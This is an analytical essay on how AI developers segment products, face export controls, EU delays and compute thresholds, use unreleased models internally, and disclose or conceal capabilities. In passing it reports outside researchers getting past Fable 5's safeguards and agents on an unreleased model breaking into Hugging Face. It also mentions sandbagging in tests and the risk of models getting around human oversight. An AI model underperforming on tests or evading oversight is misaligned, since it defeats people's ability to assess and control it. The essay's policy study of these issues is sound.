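On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screened requests. When a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be part of an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had no such barrier for hacking, and only partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the hacking ones.

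Both products cost $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens, which is evidence against price discrimination between them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, so Anthropic did charge more for the new generation as a whole. The safeguards seem to have served mainly to make a public launch acceptable, first to Anthropic, which had said in April that it would release abilities like these widely only once it could reliably prevent misuse.

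Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In effect, the order required Anthropic to start segmenting access by nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

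Anthropic and the government disagreed about how badly the safeguards had failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the demonstration the company reviewed found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters much the same after reading an analysis of Amazon's research, as O'Brien reports. The government's case is harder to assess. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says government officials feared that military intelligence users in China or Russia could exploit the models. That fear could be reasonable even if the first known bypass was minor, because a worse one might follow. But Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the concern. Jeffrey Kessler,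 who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Bad relations with Anthropic may also have made officials quicker to act. The Pentagon had already designated the company a national security risk in a dispute over military uses of AI, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models. Hostility can't fully explain the action, though, because the government also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month, although only by request.

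### How the two products came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick refers to an annex of approved entities and concludes that Anthropic had suitable safeguards against diversion (the model being passed to unauthorized people). Fable 5 stayed unavailable until July 1, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls.

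This order makes sense if officials trusted a restriction they could check. They could read the list of Mythos 5 customers, but to approve Fable 5 they had to believe that software would block dangerous requests from a very large number of unknown users.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interferes more often with harmless programming work. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that, according to Lutnick, the company had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models". Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old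 and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less than the promises, but outsiders can't separate their effects because the two came together.

The episode suggests that segmentation lowers a developer's exposure to regulation only while the regulator believes the barrier holds. In the earlier example, that belief lets the developer earn $3,900 instead of $1,000. If the regulator loses confidence in the barrier, the developer may earn nothing for a time, because both versions contain the same model and doubts about one extend to the other. Project Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 because of a weakness in the safeguards of a product designed for other people. The regulator may also be wrong about the barrier, either doubting a strong one because of a minor finding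 or trusting a weak one because nobody has reported the weakness.

Even so, a suspension this short would not deter a developer that cared only about revenue. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5% of a year. In the example, the developer would lose 5% of $3,900, or about $200, far less than the $2,900 that the public version adds. A developer would be more reluctant if it expected a permanent ban or a lasting loss of customers, and on June 12 Anthropic couldn't know that the controls would end within weeks.

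### An uncertain legal power

Another order of this kind would face legal doubts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department took the position in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil can legally count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released". A person who sends Fable 5 a question and reads the answer never sees its weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can use enough answers to train an imitation. But the export rules don't treat ordinary compiled software as released in this way, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it.

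The order also applied a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the controls ended. In November, the export-control bureau announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). The rule does not address access to models, so developers still have no published standard for when a new version would need a license. The June order named only two Anthropic products, so employees could still use any successor it didn't name inside the company.

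### Products that reach Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research center GovAI, provides the best data on segmentation by country, although it has not been formally peer-reviewed. It compares the dates of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's share was the highest, at about 26% in the EU.

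Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available at the time. GovAI found one exception, a 71-day delay for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European programmers could build on the model from the start. The study lists 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. It tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

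Several different laws contribute to such delays in Europe, though news reports often blame "AI rules" in general. Data protection law accounts for most of GovAI's cases, and *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes one of the study's authors as naming "primarily the GDPR", the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in Europe in 2023 after the Irish data regulator raised concerns, according to the think tank CEPA, which adds that the legal basis for training models on Europeans' data was still unclear. A company can easily switch off a feature for European users, but if the complaint is about the data used to train the model, it may have to train another one, which costs more than waiting.

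The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the UK has had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU enforcing its law more aggressively and to EU regulators being slow to explain how the law applies to language models. That is plausible, but the UK also lacks the EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act (DMA), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

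The DMA is a competition law that requires the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", to open some of their functions to rivals. Apple isn't in GovAI's dataset, but it provides the clearest case. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that the company would not launch its new assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU with the next version of their software, and gave no later date. The assistant would still come to Macs and the Vision Pro headset, which, as 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* points out, don't face the same gatekeeper requirements. The DMA therefore explains why Apple treated its devices differently more easily than the GDPR or the AI Act, which apply in the EU whichever device a customer uses.

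Apple and the European Commission disagree about whether the DMA made the delay necessary. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple said it had proposed an EU-specific solution that limited the data available to virtual assistants, but that the Commission had not accepted it. A Commission spokesman quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* answered that Apple had simply failed to develop a way to work with rival products while meeting EU privacy and security standards.

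GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025 and weren't enforceable until August 2026. Companies had anticipated the Act, however. In 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" if it couldn't, according to the German broadcaster DW.

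Companies' explanations should be treated with some caution. When Meta held back an advanced Llama model in 2024, it cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", which identifies no particular law. Bill Echikson of CEPA told Euronews (2024) that legal uncertainty was the main reason for such decisions, but that they could also be a way to pressure policymakers. A company would give the same public explanation in either case, so GovAI's classifications, which are based on public sources, may not distinguish between the two. Supporters of the laws deny that a delay is necessarily a loss. A consumer group argued in TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* that companies should keep products off the market until they can show that the products are lawful.

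Delays have become rarer over time. GovAI found no case from January to May 2026 in which any of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. It found some models that only selected organizations could use, including Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. After the June controls, GovAI suggested that US security concerns might now limit Europeans' access to the best models more than European regulation does.

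### Lines drawn in law

A legal threshold determines which developers have a particular duty. Lawmakers often base the threshold on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests what the model can do.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

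The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Developers may also disagree with outsiders about which of their own products count as separate models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, which assessed the summaries that the Act requires, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary. AIAL treats the two as separate models because both are large, leading systems.

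California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later modifications, and places its fullest duties on those whose gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed California's approach in SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. When a developer falls below either threshold, it avoids some duties, and the state therefore has less evidence when it writes its next rule.

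### A developer just over the line

Suppose a developer plans a model with 120 billion parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

$$6 \times (1.2\times10^{11}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 1.08\times10^{25}.$$

The model would exceed the EU's line by 8%. The developer has several lawful ways to avoid that.

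| Change of plan | Developer's own training operations | Result under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 13.5 trillion tokens | $9.72\times10^{24}$ | Below the line |
| Reduce the model to 110 billion parameters | $9.9\times10^{24}$ | Below the line |
| Modify another company's open-weight model that took $2.4\times10^{25}$ operations | $7\times10^{24}$ | Below a third of the original, so the developer is generally not the provider of a new model |
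| Keep the planned model out of the EU | $1.08\times10^{25}$ | No EU release to regulate |

Using a tenth less data would probably make the model only slightly worse. The developer could make up some of the difference by running the model longer on each answer, since the computation used to answer customers isn't training. Modifying the open-weight model could produce a stronger model than the one originally planned, because about $3.1\times10^{25}$ operations would have gone into it in total. The company that released the open-weight model would remain responsible for that model, but the developer would avoid the heavier duties.

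A developer near California's $500 million revenue threshold could avoid the law's fullest duties for another year by delaying a sale. If it were heading for $510 million in sales, it could sign a $15 million contract in January instead of December and finish the year at $495 million. Splitting into two companies wouldn't work, because the law counts affiliates together. The developer would still have to report critical safety incidents if its model exceeded the computation threshold.

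These options matter mainly to medium-sized developers. The companies with the most capable models earn many times $500 million and could get below the thresholds only by giving up their business.

It is unclear whether developers do any of this. GovAI's dataset records when and where companies released models, not how much computation they used, so it can't show whether a developer deliberately kept a model small. The missing summary for Sol doesn't show that OpenAI designed its products around the rule, either. An unusual cluster of models just below a threshold would be better evidence. But smaller models are also cheaper to run, so any single developer might end up below the threshold without having thought about the law.

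### Risk management or avoidance

Segmentation can be sound risk management. Pharmacists sell some drugs to anyone and others only on prescription, which few people would call an evasion of drug law. With only one version of its model, Anthropic would have had to either give everyone a powerful hacking tool or deny most people a useful product. It avoided both by restricting the dangerous abilities to vetted defenders.

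Risk management and avoidance should still lead to different behavior. A model doesn't suddenly become more dangerous when its training passes the legal threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, so a developer that gets below it by trimming its data by a tenth, and changes nothing else, is responding to the law. A developer that is managing risk puts safeguards on dangerous capabilities whether or not a rule requires them. By that standard, Fable 5 looks mostly like risk management. Its safeguards covered biology as well as hacking, although Executive Order 14409 defines covered models by hacking ability alone, and Anthropic says the safeguards annoyed many users. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos Preview two months before the order was issued.

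Another sign of a developer's motive is whether regulators know what its strongest model can do. A developer that restricts the public version only to prevent harm has little reason to stop officials from examining the strongest one. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But most of this evidence comes from the company, and a developer hoping for lenient rules would also want to appear careful.

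Apple keeps its assistant off iPhones in Europe but offers it on Macs there because the law treats the two devices differently, not because the assistant is more dangerous on a phone. Apple says so openly, and staying out of a market is a lawful way to comply. The decision is avoidance only in the sense that the law determined who could have the assistant.

The clearest evidence of whether risk or regulation explains the safeguards would come from a change in one while the other stayed the same. Anthropic says it will narrow Fable 5's safeguards as its classifiers get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Narrowing them when tests show fewer errors would support the company's account, but if it narrows them when officials lose interest, regulation was probably the reason for much of their breadth.

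## Internal use of unreleased models

A developer can use a model internally without releasing it. Its engineers can have the model write code, plan experiments and check results, and much of that work goes into building a better model. The America First Policy Institute calls models that only a company's own staff know about "undisclosed models", and argues that they leave a loophole in US policy. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme case. It has never released a model, and the institute says the government has no view into the company.

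The loophole is part of a broader argument that rules on release could backfire. Most AI rules take effect when a developer releases a model, but a developer can also benefit from an unreleased model by using it to speed up research on the next one. If a government makes release slower or more expensive, the argument goes, developers will keep their best models to themselves for longer. They will reach the next level of capability sooner, and officials will see less of what their models can do.

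The flaw in this argument is that a developer can use a model and sell it at the same time. Anthropic's engineers, for example, worked with Mythos 5 in the same months that outside partners did. Strict release rules therefore don't give a developer a research tool it would otherwise lack. Withholding a model helps research only by freeing staff and chips that a release would use, or by keeping rivals from training imitations on its answers.

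### What a developer saves and loses

Keeping a model internal can save developers staff time and computing power. According to the institute, staff spend weeks preparing a new model for the public. They train it to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve its performance on important tasks. After the launch, serving customers uses chips that could have run experiments.

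Lost revenue works in the other direction, because sales pay for future chips. An equation in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a sense of the trade-off. Tadepalli takes it from Ryan Greenblatt, who makes the pace of progress in AI software proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labor, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. The exponents are a modeling choice, so the results are only illustrative.

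Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power. It uses 60 for research and 30 to serve customers of its older models, and it would need the other 10 to sell its new one. If it withholds the new model, research gets 70 units instead of 60, and the pace of research rises by about 7%. Labor doesn't change, because the engineers use the new model either way. But if the lost sales later reduce the developer's total to 85 units, research gets 55, and its pace is about 4% lower than with a release.

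Investors can fund a developer in place of customers for a while. Safe Superintelligence has had no model to sell, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, according to WPXI. But shareholders presumably expect sales eventually. Withholding a product permanently costs a developer all the revenue it would have earned, rather than the two months of revenue lost to a two-month delay. The argument is therefore more convincing for longer delays than for models that are never released.

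A developer also learns from its users. Customers try things that no internal tester thought of, and outsiders report faults, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5's safeguards. A company that withholds a model loses most of this information. The loss may be small for the work most important to the argument, because a developer's own engineers can judge well whether a model writes good code or designs a useful experiment. The loss would be larger for medicine or law, where the company employs few experts.

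Internal use also takes chips and engineering work. Agents that write code for researchers run on chips that those researchers want for experiments. A new model is likely to be most expensive to run just after training, before engineers have built the infrastructure that makes it cheaper. A developer that wants thousands of copies working on research may therefore have to do some of the preparation it hoped to avoid by not releasing the model.

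### How far ahead the unreleased models are

The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026, but it doesn't explain the basis for that figure. The institute also cites OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Because o3 had already been announced, the example shows only how long the public may wait for a model it knows about.

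The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that outside reviewers knew by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August to September for Model 3, and in September to October for Model 4. By early November, Anthropic had had Model 2 for at least three months. The gap between its internal and public models may have been shorter than that, because Anthropic released other models in the meantime, including Opus 5.5, and one of them may have been about as good as Model 2.

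*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a larger but vaguer gap. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, and some said the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale. The number of sources makes a substantial gap likely, but they are anonymous, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into months or benchmark points.

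The gap between a company's internal and public models can become more serious even if it stays the same number of months. If the company's models start to improve twice as fast, a two-month gap contains as much progress as a four-month gap used to, and officials who see only the public models fall further behind.

The institute thinks another reason the gap is probably widening is that developers now give some models to vetted security firms but not to the public. This practice widens the gap between the best internal and best public models, but it doesn't necessarily leave the government less informed, because officials can learn about such a model from those firms or test it themselves.

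### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether internal use speeds up research concerns a single company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and staff surveys. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

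METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The result depends on which models and benchmarks are included.

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
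| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's acceleration figure of 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that the company had not released. An outsider who knew only the public models would have underestimated the acceleration. But 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap between unreleased and public models is widening.

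The index may also exaggerate the change. It mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates had risen again very recently.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go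 faster. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the details, but it would not justify withholding them from a regulator that could keep them confidential.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

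Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments rather than training. In Greenblatt's equation, a company would need about 3.5 times as much effective labor to double its pace if its computing power for experiments stayed fixed, but only twice as much if that computing power also doubled. After allowing for growth in computing power for experiments, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

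The disagreement is partly about whether to count AI's indirect effects. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. If so, the extra experiments are an indirect effect of using AI, and METR's higher share could still be right as a measure of what AI caused. Tadepalli's point for policy is that limits on computing power for research would slow a developer even if its engineers had an excellent model.

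Employees' impressions suggest a much greater effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. A contributor to *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains why such gains don't carry over to a whole organization. When one step in the work becomes faster, the next slowest step limits the overall speed. If a project takes five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments, a model that makes coding four times as fast shortens the project from 10 weeks to 6.25, making it only 1.6 times as fast.

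Anthropic's figures on code fit this explanation. The company reported that its output of production code per staff member in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of that code. If writing code had been the only constraint on progress, Anthropic's models should have improved by much more than METR found.

The evidence makes it likely that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, though by an uncertain amount. It does not show that withholding a model speeds up research. METR measured the effect of using AI, and Anthropic would have gained most of that effect even if it had started selling every model the day its training ended.

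### What outsiders can still see

The public sometimes learns what unreleased models can do. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Such events raise visible capability, so longer internal use doesn't necessarily lower it. But companies choose which achievements to announce, and officials can learn little from a mathematical proof about whether the same model can attack a power grid.

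Voluntary reports are more informative, though their wording matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

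A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence could be literally true and still mislead readers. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, and only because Anthropic had invited METR to review its work.

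The argument about release rules also depends on developers withholding models because of those rules. But the employees in Mills's article doubt that anyone can control the newest models, and for that reason some want to reserve future ones for internal use or stop training them. A company with such doubts might keep a model internal even if no government regulated releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, a developer that withholds a model for safety reasons but uses it to help develop its successor has dealt with only part of the danger.

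### Which rules reach inside a company

Some rules already cover internal use of AI models as well as public releases, but existing law does so unevenly. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover both risky internal uses of advanced models and public releases.

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition of a covered frontier model. The America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether this involves government access or testing during development, and if so, at what stage. It is also somewhat unclear when development ends. If a company's engineers have used a finished model daily for three months, a lawyer could call it either a working product or a model still being prepared for release. The classification has limited effect at present because the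 process is voluntary.

The June export controls applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not to its later models. The institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without being subject to any controls.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's published safety framework to explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summaries can alert state officials to a danger from a model that no customer has used, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, and the statute doesn't require the developer to give officials access to the model or its test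 scores. A separate transparency report, which describes an individual model, isn't due until the developer makes that model available to others.

The EU's AI Act mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude a model that a developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could dispute whether research on its next commercial model is "essential" to a later product. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They include this description in a report prepared for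 putting the model on the market, so the Commission may receive it only after the developer has used the model for much of that work.

The revised FRONTIER Act would be more specific. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that developers would face audits and disclosure duties covering recursive self-improvement, defined as using AI to build new models with little human involvement. That definition could exclude the way AI currently speeds up research. Anthropic told METR that AI does so mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. A company could double its pace of research with a human still in charge of every experiment, and might then argue that the requirements didn't apply. The strength of that argument will depend on the bill's final wording.

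### Disclosure when a model becomes the company's best

The America First Policy Institute wants the government to gain access to a model as soon as it matches or surpasses the company's best existing model, whatever its stage of development. The institute offers a voluntary version, which would reinterpret "under development" in the executive order, and a mandatory one. A weaker alternative would have companies report to several agencies, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models, including benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to their internal use.

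If officials knew about an unreleased model from the beginning, the developer could still keep it internal for a year, but not secret from them. A developer that had withheld models to avoid attention would then have less reason to do so, while one that had withheld them to save chips or avoid harm would hardly be affected, apart from the work of arranging access.

The institute's claim that its threshold would leave developers no further room for gaming seems too optimistic, because the threshold relies on the government's classified benchmark for hacking. A model could be a great advance in AI research but only average at hacking, and it would then never count as the company's best. If developers can't run the benchmark themselves, they also can't know exactly when a model has passed the threshold. They would have to invite the government to test every promising model, or rely on their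 own tests and risk being wrong. The mandatory version partly addresses this by including models that would be likely to qualify if tested.

### Reporting on AI that builds AI

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The requirement would apply whichever model a company used, so the company couldn't avoid it by releasing the model, keeping it secret or keeping its score on a hacking test below a threshold.

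Reporting would mainly affect what governments know. Officials could see that a company's pace of development had doubled even if its public products had barely changed, and could tighten or relax their rules accordingly. A developer that expected tighter rules would have a reason to understate its use of AI. Reporting would do little to change how long developers keep models internal, because it would not make internal use less productive.

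METR's experience suggests that such reports would be hard to interpret. Its staff had 11 weeks, extensive data and help from Anthropic's specialists, and still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. Officials would learn much less from a short form on the share of code written by AI. Useful reports would probably have to include the trend in unreleased models' scores and the computing power used for experiments, both of which companies consider sensitive.

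### Waiting before a new model works on its successors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a new model should not work on its successors for 60 to 90 days, which would slow internal use. The company is trying out a 14-day wait.

The length of the wait matters because new models now arrive quickly. The training dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 suggest that Anthropic finishes a new model roughly every 40 days. With a 14-day wait, researchers would lack the newest model for about a third of each 40-day period. With a 60-day wait, the next model would arrive before researchers could use the current one, so they would always be at least one model behind.

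A wait before internal use would also let governments delay a model's release without helping the developer's most advanced research. At present, if officials take 30 days to examine a model, the developer's engineers can spend all 30 using it to build the next one. A 60-day wait starting when the review does would prevent this, and a 14-day wait would cut their time with the model by about half.

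A waiting period would have a smaller effect on the decision to release, because the developer would lose the same research benefit whether or not it sold the model. It might make selling slightly more attractive, since the chips needed to serve customers would be less useful to researchers who had to work with an older model. To strengthen this effect, a government could shorten the wait for developers that gave the government early access.

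Somebody would have to decide what counts as work on a successor. A ban on using the new model to design experiments might still let it fix software that researchers use every day or produce training data for the next model. Checking compliance would require access to the company's internal records. Amodei has also called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to WPXI, and these evaluators could check compliance.

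A company that waited alone would also risk falling behind. Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of such a lead, so few companies are likely to wait that long unless their rivals do too.

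## Concealment and incomplete disclosure

Developers decide separately whether to release a model and whether to conceal what it can do. They can leave officials badly informed in several ways, many of them legal.

### From trade secrets to false statements

The table lists these ways roughly in order of seriousness.

| Grade | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Withholds information that officials don't need in order to judge capability or risk | Keeps its customer contracts private |
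| Late disclosure | Tells officials after the best time to act has passed | Reports a worrying test result a month after launch |
| Selective reporting | Makes true statements that leave a false impression | Publishes nine reassuring results and omits a tenth |
| Weak testing | Tests in a way that is unlikely to find a capability | Gives a model one attempt at each hacking task |
| False statements | Says something it knows to be untrue | Reports a lower score than the model achieved |

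Commercial secrecy falls outside the definition of concealment, but whether withholding information counts as commercial secrecy depends on who it is withheld from. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes voluntary commitments under which companies may keep commercially sensitive details from the public but should share more with their home governments. By that standard, Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's published review was ordinary secrecy, but refusing to give a regulator the same evidence would be concealment.

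Anthropic claimed in August that AI was not yet doubling the company's pace of research, which may have been only narrowly true. This is a borderline case, better described as selective reporting than as falsehood.

Weak testing is the hardest form of incomplete disclosure to judge. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while one who makes a hundred has a 0.6% chance. A developer that stops at ten can truthfully report that the model never succeeded. This is concealment if the developer expected a longer test to find more, and poor science if it didn't, but officials are equally uninformed in both cases. A model may also underperform in a test without its developer intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses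 this behavior, known as sandbagging.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, studies when people reveal private information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a firm will reveal even bad news if it can prove what it knows but cannot lie, and if everyone knows it has the information.

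Suppose five developers each have a model, and the models are dangerous enough to justify release delays of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days. Each developer knows the delay its own model justifies and can prove it. The regulator knows only the range, so it gives every developer that stays silent the average delay justified for the silent group.

| Developers still silent | Delay for a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
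|---|---|---|
| All five | 30 days | Those with 10 and 20 |
| Those with 30, 40 and 50 | 40 days | The one with 30 |
| Those with 40 and 50 | 45 days | The one with 40 |
| Only the one with 50 | 50 days | Nobody |

Each disclosure makes the regulator more suspicious of the developers that are still silent, so more of them disclose, until the regulator knows how dangerous every model is. Economists call this process unraveling. The developer with the most dangerous model may say nothing, but the regulator can infer the danger from its silence.

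Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that unraveling can stop if disclosure itself harms the developer that discloses. Suppose that proving the number means revealing trade secrets, which hurts a developer as much as 12 extra days of delay would. If all the developers start out silent again, those with 10 and 20 still disclose. The developer with 30 would face the equivalent of 42 days of delay if it disclosed and 40 if it didn't. It stays silent along with the two more dangerous cases, and the regulator can't tell the three apart.

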